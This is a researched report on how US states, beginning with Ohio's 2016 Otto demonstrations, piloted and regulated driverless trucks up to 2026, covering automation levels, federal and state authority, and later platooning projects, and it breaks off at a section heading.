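# Driverless truck pilots and early deployment rules in US states, from Ohio's 2016 initiative to 2026

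## What a driverless truck is and who regulates it

A driverless truck travels on public roads with no human driving or supervising from inside it. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving within set conditions. Most of these trucks are tractor-trailers, which weigh up to 80,000 pounds loaded. US states have let companies test such systems on heavy trucks since 2015, at first with a licensed person in the driver's seat. Some states now let companies haul freight with nobody aboard.

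States and the federal government share authority over these trucks. States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic and insurance laws. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicles, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates the companies that run trucks in interstate commerce. Lawmakers and agencies wrote most of these rules assuming a human would be driving.

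### A trip from Dallas to Houston

Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, chose the route between Dallas and Houston for its first driverless freight service. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published shortly before the launch, says the trucks would drive from a terminal in south Dallas to another in north Houston. Both terminals are outside the dense part of the city, so the trucks spend little of the trip off the highway, and Aurora controls the inspections and maintenance at each end.

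Between the terminals, the ADS repeats the same few steps. Cameras pick up lane markings, signs and traffic lights. Radar measures the position of other vehicles and keeps working in rain and fog that hamper cameras. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, adds a three-dimensional picture. The software compares this data with a detailed stored map to work out where the truck is, then plans a path. Some of the planning follows rules that engineers wrote, such as stopping at a red light, and the rest comes from machine learning on the behavior of expert drivers. The system then steers, brakes and accelerates along the path, revising it as the traffic changes.

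It can do this only within its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which an ADS is designed to work. Aurora's trucks were to cruise at 65 mph, go up to 75 mph to merge or overtake, and run by day or night. Driverless trips could go ahead in sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph, but not on icy roads, which were outside the domain. It is less clear whether the domain included rain. Aurora listed light to medium rain among the conditions it expected to cover at launch or during 2025, but its plans for later that year also included driverless running in bad weather. A developer may well let its system drive in rain under supervision before letting it do so alone, so for any pilot it matters whether a company is describing its supervised or its driverless domain.

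If the weather turns bad halfway to Houston, nozzles clean the sensors with compressed air and washer fluid, and the truck slows down if that doesn't restore them. Once conditions fall outside the domain, the ADS has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, such as parked on the shoulder. Torc Robotics (2024), another truck developer, describes the same fallback for any problem that keeps its ADS from operating safely. Stopping beside fast traffic is itself risky, and the duty to set out warning triangles depended on having a person aboard. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported that FMCSA granted a five-year exemption in October 2026.

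A truck that meets a problem such as an unusual road closure can also request remote assistance, which is advice from a distant worker who, unlike a remote driver, does not steer or brake. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's assistants work in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh, and that the company rules out remote driving. The software follows a suggestion only when it finds a safe way to do so. If an assistant asks the truck to pull over, for example, the software chooses where, according to Aurora's website. If nobody answers a request, the truck should make a safe maneuver on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

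Markey had also asked how often the trucks request human help. Interiano replied that the frequency varies and gave no figure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the trucks rely on human judgment, even if no human touches the controls.

### Levels of automation, and who sits in the cab

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, and the US Department of Transportation (DOT) has adopted its scale. FMCSA's *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019), a notice asking for public comment on possible rules, sets it out:

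- Level 0 has no driving automation, though the vehicle may have safety features such as emergency braking.
- Level 1 controls either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2 controls both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3 does all the driving in set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- Level 4 does all the driving in set conditions and also handles its own failures, without expecting anyone to step in.
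- Level 5 does the same in all conditions.

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. On a clear interstate, a Level 2 truck might look much like a Level 4 truck, since both hold their lane and their distance. If a tire bursts or a sensor fails, however, a Level 2 truck relies on its driver to respond, while a Level 4 system must respond itself. FMCSA's *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)* (2023), a follow-up notice, sets the legal dividing line between Levels 3 and 4. Trucks up to Level 3 must have a licensed driver behind the wheel at all times. Aurora's trucks are Level 4 because their system works without a human, but only inside its domain.

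The level describes the system's design, not who is in the cab. Developers usually begin with a safety driver, a licensed person in the driver's seat who watches the road and must take over when needed. Aurora calls these people vehicle operators. An observer rides along but has no duty to drive, and companies may still count miles with only an observer aboard as driverless. As early as 2017, the Volpe Center, a federal transportation research institute, reviewed the trucking rules and distinguished trucks that need a human driver from those that carry only a non-driving technician or nobody.

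Where a person sits in the truck does not establish their role. *Aurora Advances Autonomous Trucking Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, includes a May 2025 headline that Aurora had put a human back behind the wheel. That person could be a safety driver or an observer. With a safety driver aboard, a trip without incident may be partly due to the human. A trip with an observer is better evidence of how well the truck drives itself, though the observer might still intervene in an emergency, a possibility that an empty cab removes.

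### Why a loaded truck is harder to automate than a car

At 80,000 pounds, a full tractor-trailer weighs roughly twenty times as much as a typical car and needs much more road to stop, though published estimates vary. At 55 mph in ideal conditions, FMCSA gives an average of 196 feet for a loaded tractor-trailer and 133 feet for a passenger vehicle. At 65 mph, Roeth's *Learning to safely share the road with trucks* gives up to 525 feet for a truck, while Drive Safe SD, a South Dakota road-safety campaign, gives more than 600, twice its figure for a car. FMCSA's public advice in *Long Stopping Distances* (2016) was almost two football fields at highway speed, or a little under 600 feet.

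The extra speed cannot account for all of that gap. Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Controlling Speed* teaches new drivers that braking distance grows with the square of speed, so 196 feet at 55 mph becomes only about 275 at 65. The larger figures probably include the time a driver takes to notice and react, during which a truck at 65 mph covers 95 feet every second. An ADS may react faster than a person, which would shorten the distance, but a wet road would lengthen it. As a working figure, the sensors need to detect a stopped car or debris about 600 feet ahead.

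Aurora reported that the long-range lidar on the trucks it launched with could detect objects more than 450 meters away, or nearly 1,500 feet. A truck at 65 mph covers that distance in about 15 seconds. The company also said this lidar gave almost nine seconds more warning than conventional lidar at highway speed. At 65 mph, that implies conventional lidar has a range of about 620 feet, hardly more than the truck needs to stop. These are Aurora's own figures, and the software must also identify an object once the lidar detects it. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reported that newer, cheaper hardware followed in July 2026.

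A truck's handling also changes with its load. Aurora hauls dry vans, refrigerated trailers and shipping containers, which are not always full. According to the Georgia manual, truck brakes, tires and springs work best under a full load, so an empty truck has less grip on the road and needs a longer distance to stop. Vision Zero ND, North Dakota's road-safety program, warns other motorists that a trailer's tall sides catch the wind like a sail, which helps explain Aurora's wind limits.

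A driverless truck has an easier job than a driverless car in one way, because it rarely meets pedestrians or cyclists on the highway, while a car in a city deals with them all day. But this also means that trucks collect little data on people in the road. To get enough, Aurora had to stage encounters on closed tracks, with figures lying in the lane.

### Who regulates what

NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, describes how the states and the federal government divide regulation. States license human drivers, register vehicles, pass and enforce traffic laws, and regulate insurance and liability, and they may also inspect vehicles. NHTSA sets safety standards for new vehicles and equipment, investigates defects and oversees recalls. USDOT's *AV Fact Sheet Model State Policy* had described the states' role in the same terms a year earlier. *The Road Ahead for Driverless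 Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the department's national strategy of September 2026 did not change this division.

FMCSA regulates motor carriers, the companies legally responsible for operating commercial trucks. It sets rules for drivers' qualifications and working hours, and for truck inspection and maintenance. A third agency, the Federal Highway Administration, handles national standards for signs and road markings and limits on truck size and weight.

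NHTSA does not approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that it meets the standards, and the agency can act later if a vehicle does not comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) notes that those standards mostly concern human-driven vehicles. They are a problem for a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, but much less of one for an ordinary tractor that keeps its controls and has an ADS added. None of them measures how well an ADS drives. In September 2026, according to Fischer, NHTSA was still preparing an advance notice, which is an early step toward a rule on minimum performance standards.

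In 2017, NHTSA urged states to let the federal government alone regulate the design and performance of automated driving, even though no federal standard for it existed. NHTSA could still order a recall if a defect came to light, but no government body had to test the system's driving beforehand.

### Why a state could allow an empty cab first

Because states write traffic law and license drivers, a legislature could decide that a truck driven by an automated driving system (ADS) needed no licensed human inside. NHTSA encouraged states to look for legal obstacles to ADSs, such as laws requiring a hand on the steering wheel.

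Federal trucking rules might have blocked driverless trucks. In September 2017, FMCSA said it believed the rules required a trained commercial driver behind the wheel at all times, unless it had granted a waiver or exemption. Six months later it was reconsidering, because no passage in the rules said so. By its 2019 notice, FMCSA had concluded that the regulations "do not explicitly require human operators or drivers" and that it would stop assuming a human was aboard a Level 4 truck operating within its domain. A state law passed in 2017 could therefore settle the question at the state level while interstate carriers still faced doubt about the federal rules. FMCSA later resolved that doubt by reinterpreting the existing rules, without issuing a new one.

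FMCSA insisted that driverless trucks remained under its oversight and that it could still act against an unsafe carrier, but in February 2023 it was still asking whether carriers should have to notify it before running a truck with no one behind the wheel. That September, Sutula (2023), an FMCSA division chief, wrote in *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* that there were "no Federal guardrails to provide adequate safety oversight" of carriers using the technology, and only limited regulation by states. FMCSA had scheduled a proposed rule for August 2026, but it had not appeared by the time DOT released its automated vehicle strategy on September 3, according to Lockridge (2026) in *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*.

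Because federal law did not address driverless trucks, a state could allow them, but this gave the trucks no right to enter states with stricter laws. Lockridge counts these differences between state laws among the biggest challenges developers face in planning multistate routes.

### Self-certification, permits and safety cases

Under self-certification, the company itself declares that its vehicle meets the legal conditions. Federal vehicle standards work this way, and several states took the same approach to driverless operation. In a permit system, an agency must approve each stage of testing and deployment beforehand. California's April 2026 rules, for example, require a developer to get separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles, first to test with a driver, then to test without one, and then to carry freight commercially.

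A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aurora's safety case for supervised trucks relies partly on how it trains its vehicle operators. That part doesn't apply to trips without a driver, so the company built a separate safety case for them. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Aurora completed it before its Texas launch. California requires developers to submit a safety case to get a permit, and the law firm Covington notes that the state's motor vehicle department will evaluate the substance, with outside technical help if it wants. NHTSA has long encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, such as Aurora's 2025 report, but these are voluntary, and the agency neither approves nor comments on them.

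## Ohio's 2016 self-driving truck initiative and the demonstrations before it

From November 29 to December 1, 2016, Ohio ran a self-driving truck from the company Otto on its highways, with someone in the driver's seat the whole time. On the second day, Governor John Kasich announced $15 million for fiber-optic cable and sensors along one of the roads the truck used. These trips were more cautious than Otto's earlier ones in Nevada and Colorado, where a truck had driven itself with the driver's seat empty.

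### Nevada's license, and Otto's run without one

In 2011, Nevada became the first state to open its roads to tests of automated vehicles, but officials had not thought about trucks. When the truck maker Daimler asked about testing one, the state's first response was "an automatic no," as Sanborn, a Nevada official, recalled in FleetOwner's *Nevada officials say autonomous-truck era drawing near*. A presentation by Daimler changed their minds. On May 5, 2015, Governor Brian Sandoval handed over license plates for two trucks from Daimler's Freightliner brand, according to DW's *Self-drive trucks on US roads* (2015).

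Daimler called the model Inspiration. *Daimler's self-driving big rig makes big entrance in Nevada* (Pierceall, 2015) reported the company's claim that this was the first self-driving semi-truck licensed for public roads, and that the license covered business as well as testing. At its debut that evening, the truck crossed the Hoover Dam with a driver steering. Its automation system, Highway Pilot, was only for highways, and the driver switched it on after reaching one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are you ready to share the road with a self-piloting big rig?* noted that the truck was not entirely autonomous and that a licensed driver still had a key role. The truck was therefore Level 3 at most on the SAE scale.

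Former Google engineers founded Otto in January 2016 to build kits that would let existing trucks drive themselves on highways. That May, the company filmed one of its trucks on Interstate 80 in Nevada with nobody in the driver's seat, though it had no license for the test. CDLLife, a news site for truckers, reported that Nevada required a permit application, proof of 10,000 miles of earlier testing, a $5 million bond, a special red license plate, and qualified drivers in both front seats. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had warned Otto that the run would break its rules. According to Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car partner skirted state rules to get noticed* (2016), Otto decided that a month of licensing, modification and testing would take too long.

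Both accounts rest on a single investigation by Backchannel, a technology magazine. One Nevada official called the drive "illegal" and threatened to close the state's autonomous vehicle program, but the state could do little else because its rules carried no serious penalty. Anthony Levandowski, a co-founder of Otto, had helped shape those rules while working at Google. Otto argued that the drive was not a test of full autonomy because an engineer in the back had monitored the truck. Law professors interviewed by Backchannel doubted that monitoring would count unless the person was at the wheel.

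The video helped make Otto well known, and Uber bought the company in August 2016. Press reports put the price at $680 million, but Harris later concluded in *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap* that Otto seemed to have received far less.

Nevada's law remained unclear after the episode. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2017) record Steven Hill, the governor's economic development director, saying that the people who wrote the law had mostly been thinking of individuals using their own vehicles. It was therefore doubtful whether a business could run a vehicle with no human at the wheel. Hill was presenting a bill to settle the matter, one of several that states took up that year.

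### The beer delivery in Colorado

Otto asked for permission before its next trip, a delivery down Interstate 25 in Colorado. It planned the trip with Anheuser-Busch, the brewer of Budweiser, which wanted to see how self-driving trucks might help its business. Colonel Scott Hernandez, chief of the Colorado State Patrol, said in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Truck Delivers* that Colorado had no law banning or allowing such a test. The patrol therefore set its own conditions. It inspected the truck, checked Otto's safety record and treated the delivery as a special event.

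Hernandez's deputy, Mark Savage, was skeptical at first. He later described the months of testing at a trucking conference, according to FleetOwner's *Colorado officer recounts how Otto's autonomous beer delivery became reality*. On one run, the truck struggled to stay in its lane near Mile High Stadium in Denver, where the highway curved through a construction zone. Many car drivers had trouble there too, but Savage would not back the project until the system improved. Within weeks, Otto had adjusted the system to handle the same stretch precisely. The truck later completed five off-highway tests in a row without a human taking over.

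The delivery, 51,744 cans of beer from Anheuser-Busch's facility in Loveland, took place before dawn on October 20, 2016. A professional driver took the truck onto the interstate at Fort Collins, engaged the system, and moved to the sleeper berth. The truck drove itself south through Denver to Colorado Springs, covering about 120 of the trip's 133 miles. About two hours after leaving the seat, the driver returned to take the exit. Anheuser-Busch (2016) said the driver had monitored the whole automated stretch from the berth and never intervened.

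CNN's *A self-driving truck just hauled 51,744 cans of Budweiser* (2016) reported that two tow trucks drove the truck's route first, looking for vehicles parked on the highway. Four patrol cars and three Otto vehicles then surrounded the truck on the trip. Shailen Bhatt, head of the state's transportation department, rode in one of the patrol cars and called the legal position a gray area.

Accounts differ on where the driver sat. According to FleetOwner's report of Savage's talk, the driver stayed in the driver's seat for the entire trip. CNN, Transport Topics and the companies' announcement, all published within days of the run, describe an empty seat on the interstate, so the driver was much more likely in the sleeper berth for that stretch. The truck was still not driverless, because a person was supervising it from inside.

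However, that person could not have reached the brake quickly enough to respond to a sudden emergency, so for two hours the software had to handle whatever happened on the highway without immediate human help. That was a harder task than it had on the later trips in Ohio. But the escort and the early hour removed many of the difficulties of highway driving, such as cars cutting in or stopping ahead. The lane trouble in Denver was probably the project's most useful finding. It appeared in a rehearsal, so Otto had time to fix it before filming. Improving the truck's performance on one known curve is weaker evidence of how it would handle curves it had never seen.

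Otto called the trip the world's first commercial shipment by a self-driving truck. Lior Ron, another co-founder, said Anheuser-Busch had paid "an average market rate" for the load, so the trip was commercial in that sense. But seven vehicles escorted the truck, and no freight company could afford that for every trailer. Long-haul carriers moved Anheuser-Busch's beer 450 million miles a year. James Sembrot, who ran logistics strategy at the brewer, estimated that self-driving technology would eventually make the carriers' trucks 20 to 35 percent more fuel-efficient and cut the brewer's fuel surcharges by $50 million.

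### Three days in Ohio

Ohio was preparing for self-driving vehicles before the beer delivery made news. In August 2016, the director of the Ohio Turnpike, a 241-mile toll road across the north of the state, said officials were moving toward allowing tests there. State officials also promoted Ohio's car industry, universities, freight business and changeable weather as reasons to test in the state. *Otto to Test Autonomous Rig in Ohio* (Berg, 2016) reported that the first public demonstration was due on Monday, November 28. Kasich canceled his appearance that morning after a stabbing attack at Ohio State University, and the state postponed the event.

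The truck made its first trip for the state the next day. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Truck Hauls Tanker in Ohio as State Invests in Smart Infrastructure* describes it hauling an empty tanker from Columbus to Bellefontaine for the Ohio Department of Transportation (ODOT), on Interstates 70 and 270 and US Route 33. It carried two drivers and traveled in ordinary daytime traffic without a police escort. Matt Bruning, a spokesman for ODOT, said the department had wanted to see the truck drive under real-world conditions. Otto said the self-driving mode was "primarily" engaged on the main part of the trip, so humans may have driven some of it.

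On November 30, Kasich announced the $15 million beside Route 33 in Dublin, a suburb of Columbus. The money was for a 35-mile stretch of four-lane, limited-access highway between Dublin and East Liberty, which the state named the Smart Mobility Corridor. After the ceremony, Otto's truck pulled a state-owned tanker along the corridor. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Ohio DOT, Otto Initiate 'Smart Mobility Corridor'* (2016) reports that the tanker, which normally carried brine for de-icing roads, was empty that day and that a driver sat in the cab, ready to take over. ODOT reported no problems.

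Otto also made its scheduled run on the Turnpike on December 1, and Associated Press' *Self-driving truck hits the road for debut on Ohio Turnpike* (2016) reported it the same day. A journalist from Toledo's newspaper, The Blade, met the truck along the way. According to The Blade's *Otto not quite all driverless, but it can help ease load* (2016), the truck left the Turnpike's headquarters in Berea and headed west to a service plaza near Genoa, where reporters met it, then continued to the Interstate 280 interchange in Lake Township.

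The Blade gives the fullest description of how Otto supervised its truck. Two employees took turns in the driver's seat: a test driver named Martin, who had spent more than nine years as an owner-operator, and Matt Grigsby, the project's software manager, who also held a commercial license. For most of the trip, Grigsby rode in the sleeper compartment and monitored the system on a laptop. Whoever was driving could take back control by touching the accelerator or brake, moving the steering wheel or flicking the switch that had turned the system on. If all of those failed, the driver could press a large red button to cut power to the automation.

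The truck could speed up, slow down and change lanes on a controlled-access highway, but Grigsby acknowledged that Otto had not designed it for other roads or city streets, and that it could not back up to a loading dock or check that its cargo was secure. He called it a "highway autopilot" and said that in gusty wind like that day's, it held its lane more smoothly than a human could. Martin did not expect fully driverless trucks for the foreseeable future.

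### Running without a statute

Ohio had no law on automated vehicles when the truck ran, but two state representatives had introduced a bill on October 25, the day Otto announced its beer delivery. Marcy explains in *Bill Analysis H.B. 608*, written for Ohio's legislative research staff, that the bill would have authorized only manufacturers to test automated vehicles on public roads. A licensed person would have had to be in the vehicle, watching the road and able to take immediate control. That would probably have ruled out a repeat of the Colorado trip, since a driver in a sleeper berth can't take over at once.

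Ohio's most likely legal basis was therefore the lack of any prohibition, much as in Colorado. A licensed driver sat at the controls and could override the system by tapping the brake, so the state could treat the truck as an ordinary one with an unusual form of cruise control. Having a driver present also let Otto avoid any doubt about the federal trucking rules. Nevada had written special rules, with no serious penalty for breaking them, but Ohio had no such rules and relied on an agreement between ODOT, the Turnpike and Otto about how the trips would go.

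An agreement like that works while the company wants the state's goodwill. It would have been a poor basis for tests with nobody in the driver's seat, because nobody had established who would be responsible for a traffic offense or a crash. H.B. 608 was meant to settle this. The operator would be the licensed person aboard or, if nobody suitable was aboard, whoever had switched the system on.

### What a supervised trip could show

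ODOT's Bruning said there were "no issues whatsoever" on the November 29 trip and that an onlooker would not have known the truck was driving itself. ODOT did not tell the trade press how often the drivers took over or what share of the miles the system drove, and it provided no record of hard braking or lane departures. Adam Greenslade, the Turnpike's spokesman, told The Blade that the agency would not have allowed the truck on the road if it were unsafe and that human error causes most accidents, but neither point is evidence about this particular truck.

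The trips showed that Otto's system could hold a lane and keep its distance on a limited-access highway in daytime traffic, without a convoy around it, and that a driver could hand over control and take it back. They also showed that state agencies were willing to lend Otto a trailer and let it use a road, which mattered to the company. Otto's head of policy, Ognen Stojanovski, called the tanker trip "a proof of concept" for using the technology in Ohio.

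The demonstrations provided very little evidence about safety, because even an unsafe system could quite often complete a single trip without a failure. For example, a system that failed at random about once every 100 miles, badly enough to need a human, would be too unreliable to drive alone. It would still complete the 35 miles of Route 33 without a failure about 70 percent of the time, and Colorado's 120 miles about 30 percent of the time.

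The choice of roads also made a trouble-free trip more likely. State officials told the Associated Press that the Turnpike was a good place to start because it was fairly straight and flat, with wide lane markings. Otto's truck had made several trips along Route 33 before the ceremony, according to local television coverage collected by the City of Dublin (2016). Because the tanker was empty, the trip showed little about stopping a full load of 80,000 pounds, and the system did not have to handle the surge of liquid that drivers of partly full tankers have to manage.

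The driver's presence makes a trip without incident even harder to interpret. Developers can estimate what the truck would have done alone by recording each takeover and simulating what would have followed. Without those records, a supervised trip tests the truck and driver together. That combination may be very safe, but nobody proposed removing the driver on that basis. Greenslade said it was "a long way off before the person is removed from the truck."

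### Who stood to gain

"Who would ever want to be called the Rust Belt?" Governor Kasich asked at the November 30 ceremony, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Ohio to invest $15M on corridor for testing smart vehicles* (2016). He urged Ohioans to correct anyone who used the term. A few days earlier, he had posted that states embracing self-driving vehicles would be among the first to benefit from new industries and jobs, according to Overdrive's *Autonomous truck startup Otto set to haul second load*.

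JobsOhio, the state's privatized job-creation office, soon used the run to promote the state. Its *Ohio Leads in Innovative Transportation Technology* (2017) said that Otto had chosen Ohio to test its truck, praised the state's weather and laboratories, and gave a telephone number for the JobsOhio automotive team. Dublin, with more than 50 automotive companies along the corridor, also had a stake, as did the Transportation Research Center, a 4,500-acre proving ground at the East Liberty end, and ODOT's partners Honda and Ohio State University. Columbus, which had won a national "Smart City" competition, was already receiving $40 million in federal money, and Dublin and its neighbors were receiving $6 million to extend their fiber networks and equip government vehicles.

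In 2016, trucking companies expected to gain by keeping the driver aboard and letting them rest while the truck drove itself. Martin told The Blade that a driver covering 2,500 miles a week could easily add another 1,000 while lying in the sleeper. The same truck and driver would then cover 40 percent more miles, but only if time in the berth did not count toward the federal limit on working hours. Richard Bishop, a transportation technology consultant, told Transport Topics that the business case for self-driving trucks might depend on relaxing those limits. Developers later planned to remove the driver, which made the limits much less important but made safety a much harder problem.

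Drivers' prospects got less attention at the ceremony. Columbus Business First pointed out the next day that truck driving was the most common job in Ohio. Thomas Balzer, president of the Ohio Trucking Association, welcomed the demonstrations as a showcase for the state but said there was "no better safety feature in the truck than an attentive, well-trained, skilled driver."

### What the Route 33 equipment was for

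Otto's truck used cameras, radar and lidar that worked without the $15 million corridor, and Greenslade told The Blade that the truck's control system was completely independent of the highway. The corridor's equipment had not yet been installed, and work was due to begin in May 2017. However, the City of Dublin's announcement described the truck at the ceremony as "equipped with fiber optic sensors and connected vehicle technology," which could easily have led readers to conclude that the state was paying for the technology that made the truck drive itself.

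The money was mainly for connected vehicles, which exchange messages with roadside equipment and each other but may still have human drivers. Sensors along Route 33 were meant to give ODOT better traffic counts, ice warnings and faster accident reports. They would also give researchers data from a road that carried up to 50,000 vehicles a day. Bishop thought such equipment was useful but not essential for developing automated trucks.

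Transport Topics' *ODOT Autonomous Vehicle Testing Includes Smart Corridor Truck Applications* reports that ODOT then laid 432 strands of fiber-optic cable to link roadside units that could alert suitably equipped vehicles to hazards and delays. The work cost $3.5 million, paid from state and federal fuel taxes. Vehicles could also send information to ODOT, such as a warning from a car's anti-ice system. James Barna, the department's chief engineer, hoped eventually to open the road to truck platooning, in which two or more trucks link electronically and travel close together to save fuel.

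Balzer, whose members' fuel taxes helped pay for the cable, had become less enthusiastic. Balzer said Ohio trucking companies did not use in-cab devices that communicated with the road, and the state had potholes to fill: "We can't be siphoning it off for pet projects." Barna conceded that Route 33 carried fewer trucks than the state's big interstates, though that also made it easier to test on. The corridor was therefore hard to justify by its use as an investment in trucking, but easier to justify as a place for car makers and researchers to test communications.

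### Uber leaves trucking

Otto did not last long enough to use it. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber over technology that Levandowski had allegedly taken from Google, and Uber fired Levandowski in 2017. Harris reported that the lawsuit stalled Uber's work on self-driving vehicles and drove engineers away. Uber merged Otto into its Advanced Technologies Group and closed the truck program in July 2018 to concentrate on cars.

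The closure came 20 months after the ceremony in Dublin. Uber had legal and commercial reasons to narrow its work, so the closure does not show that Otto's system was unsafe. But a successful demonstration turned out to be a poor guide to whether a company would stay in the business, and Ohio had to look for other truck developers.

### The executive orders and the law now

In January 2018, Governor Kasich created DriveOhio, an office within ODOT intended as a "one-stop shop" for developers who would otherwise have to deal with several agencies. On May 9, he signed Executive Order 2018-04K, which set formal rules and opened every public road in the state to tests of Level 3, 4 and 5 vehicles. Associated Press' *Kasich orders all Ohio roads open to smart vehicle testing* (2018) presented the order as part of the same effort to make Ohio a hub for smart vehicles. By then, 33 states had already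 announced initiatives, issued orders or passed laws, according to Billington's *Ohio welcomes autonomous vehicle testing to its roads* (2018).

Transport Topics' *Gov. John Kasich Opens Ohio Roads to Autonomous Testing* sets out the conditions, which applied to trucks as well as cars. A company had to register its vehicles with DriveOhio, submit a report on how it would test safely, and comply with FMCSA's standards. It also had to name an operator for each vehicle, who could be an employee, or a faculty member or student at a university. The operator had to actively monitor the vehicle and report any collision.

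The operator did not have to be inside, and in this the order was far more permissive than H.B. 608 had been:

| | H.B. 608, as introduced in 2016 | Executive Order 2018-04K |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Manufacturers only | Companies that register with DriveOhio |
| Person responsible | Licensed driver in the vehicle, able to take over at once | Designated operator, inside or outside the vehicle |
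| Testing with nobody aboard | Not allowed | Allowed, after telling the state where |
| Insurance | $1 million per accident | Required, amount unclear |
| Sanction | $10,000 fine for each day of violation | Governor may halt the tests |

According to Gardner Business Media's *Ohio to Allow Driverless Vehicle Testing*, if nobody was aboard during a test, the person monitoring from elsewhere also had to be able to take remote control if necessary, and the company had to notify local communities as well as the state. Read strictly, the remote-control requirement would exclude a company such as Aurora, which rules out remote driving.

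The order also set up a voluntary program to match towns with companies. Towns that joined would list the features they could offer for testing, such as hills, roundabouts and two-lane roads. Companies would give DriveOhio their own account of their safety approach, and the governor could stop the tests if they proved unsafe. Unlike a permit system, the order did not require the state to judge whether a vehicle drove well enough before it went on the road.

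Ohio still relies on executive orders. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Regulations and Committee*, a summary of the state's rules, cites the 2018 order and a second order, 2019-26D, which amended the rules in October 2019 under Kasich's successor, Mike DeWine. Companies must still register, report their safety approach and designate an operator responsible for obeying traffic laws. The University of Washington's *Ohio*, an entry in a table of state laws, lists a 2019 bill, H.B. 26, as failed after a line-item veto.

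The orders cover testing, and the federal summary describes no separate approval for regular commercial service. A company that wanted to haul freight through Ohio with no one in the cab would therefore have less legal assurance than in a state with a statute. A later governor could also withdraw the orders without a vote, so even though their conditions are light, they give companies less certainty when deciding where to build terminals.

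### Rural roads and truck platoons

The Ohio Department of Transportation (ODOT) soon used the 2018 order in a bid for federal money. In *D.A.T.A. in Ohio*, its proposal for a four-year project on rural roads, the department said its tests could start without delay because the order already allowed them. It asked for just under $10 million toward a total of $17.8 million. ODOT argued that most testing had taken place in dense cities, while 54 percent of road deaths happened on rural roads. It planned to run Level 3 passenger vehicles and Level 3 trucks in platoons, partly in the hilly Appalachian southeast of the state.

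On paper, this was a much better experiment than the one in 2016. Vehicles would start on a closed track, where the team could stage encounters with dummy cars and pedestrians, then move to public roads with specially trained safety drivers. The system would save extra data from before and after any sudden braking, sudden lane change or hard acceleration, and the driver could press a dashboard button to flag anything else. Researchers could then recreate the event in simulation or on the track, changing one condition at a time to find the cause. ODOT promised to share the data with federal officials and the public.

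The plan also included a test of roadside equipment. Vehicles would first drive rural roads without it. ODOT would then install roadside units there and see whether the vehicles handled work zones, merges and sharp curves better. It would also add data from Route 33 to the comparison. If Ohio had run this test before 2016, it would have known whether a corridor like Route 33 was worth building for automated vehicles.

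The project went ahead, and the team built and tested Level 2 and Level 3 vehicles, according to *Driving Change*, a slide presentation on Ohio's programs. Both levels need a human driver, so the project did not test vehicles without one.

ODOT's next truck project returned to the interstate in April 2025, when two trucks began hauling freight on Interstate 70 between Columbus and Indianapolis for EASE Logistics, a company based in Dublin, Ohio. Indiana's transportation department was a partner in the project, which had a multi-year budget of $8.8 million. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck platooning test aims to boost technology's adoption in Midwest* reported that the states wanted to encourage a technology that developers had tested less in the Midwest than in the warmer South.

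The trucks used a platooning system that Kratos Defense first developed for the US military. AASHTO Journal's *Ohio DOT, Indiana DOT Help Test Autonomous Trucks* explains that the system links the trucks electronically, so that the driver in front controls the speed and direction of both. The second truck steers, accelerates and brakes itself to follow the same path. According to the states' news release, *Ohio and Indiana Deploy Partially Automated Trucks on I-70*, professional drivers sat behind the wheel of both trucks throughout and could switch the system off.

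"Partially automated" was a fair label, because a follower that copies the truck in front has a much easier task than a Level 4 truck, which must decide when to change lanes or brake for debris. In a newsletter, DriveOhio (2025) still described a Kratos platoon that carried tires and equipment to a NASCAR race in Indianapolis that July as the first use of "driverless truck technology" in motorsports logistics. According to PennDOT, a coalition of agencies from Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan had already demonstrated platooning in the region with the developer Locomation, sending two linked trucks from Pittsburgh to Michigan.

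On August 11, 2025, ODOT reported more than 2,700 miles in platooning mode, nearly 50 deliveries and better fuel efficiency, according to CDLLife's *Automated platooning semi trucks achieved 2,700 miles as part of I-70 project* (2025). ODOT released no such figures in 2016, but the mileage is small. Martin estimates that one truck driver covers about 2,500 miles in a week. The round trip was 356 miles, and *Driving Change* counted 63 percent of it, or about 224 miles, as eligible for data collection. The total therefore equals about 12 round trips over that stretch in four months. This is enough to find practical problems with linking trucks in traffic, but far too little to measure how often they crash.

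The same project has since moved beyond platooning. S&P Global's *Einride and EASE Logistics deploy Level 4 autonomous electric trucks in Ohio* reports that Einride, a maker of self-driving electric trucks, has begun a trial between EASE warehouses in Marysville, on the Route 33 corridor. The trucks drive on company property and local roads, the kind of driving that Otto left to humans in 2016. If no one is aboard, Ohio's orders still require an operator to monitor each truck remotely.

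## How states made driverless trucks legal, 2017 to 2019

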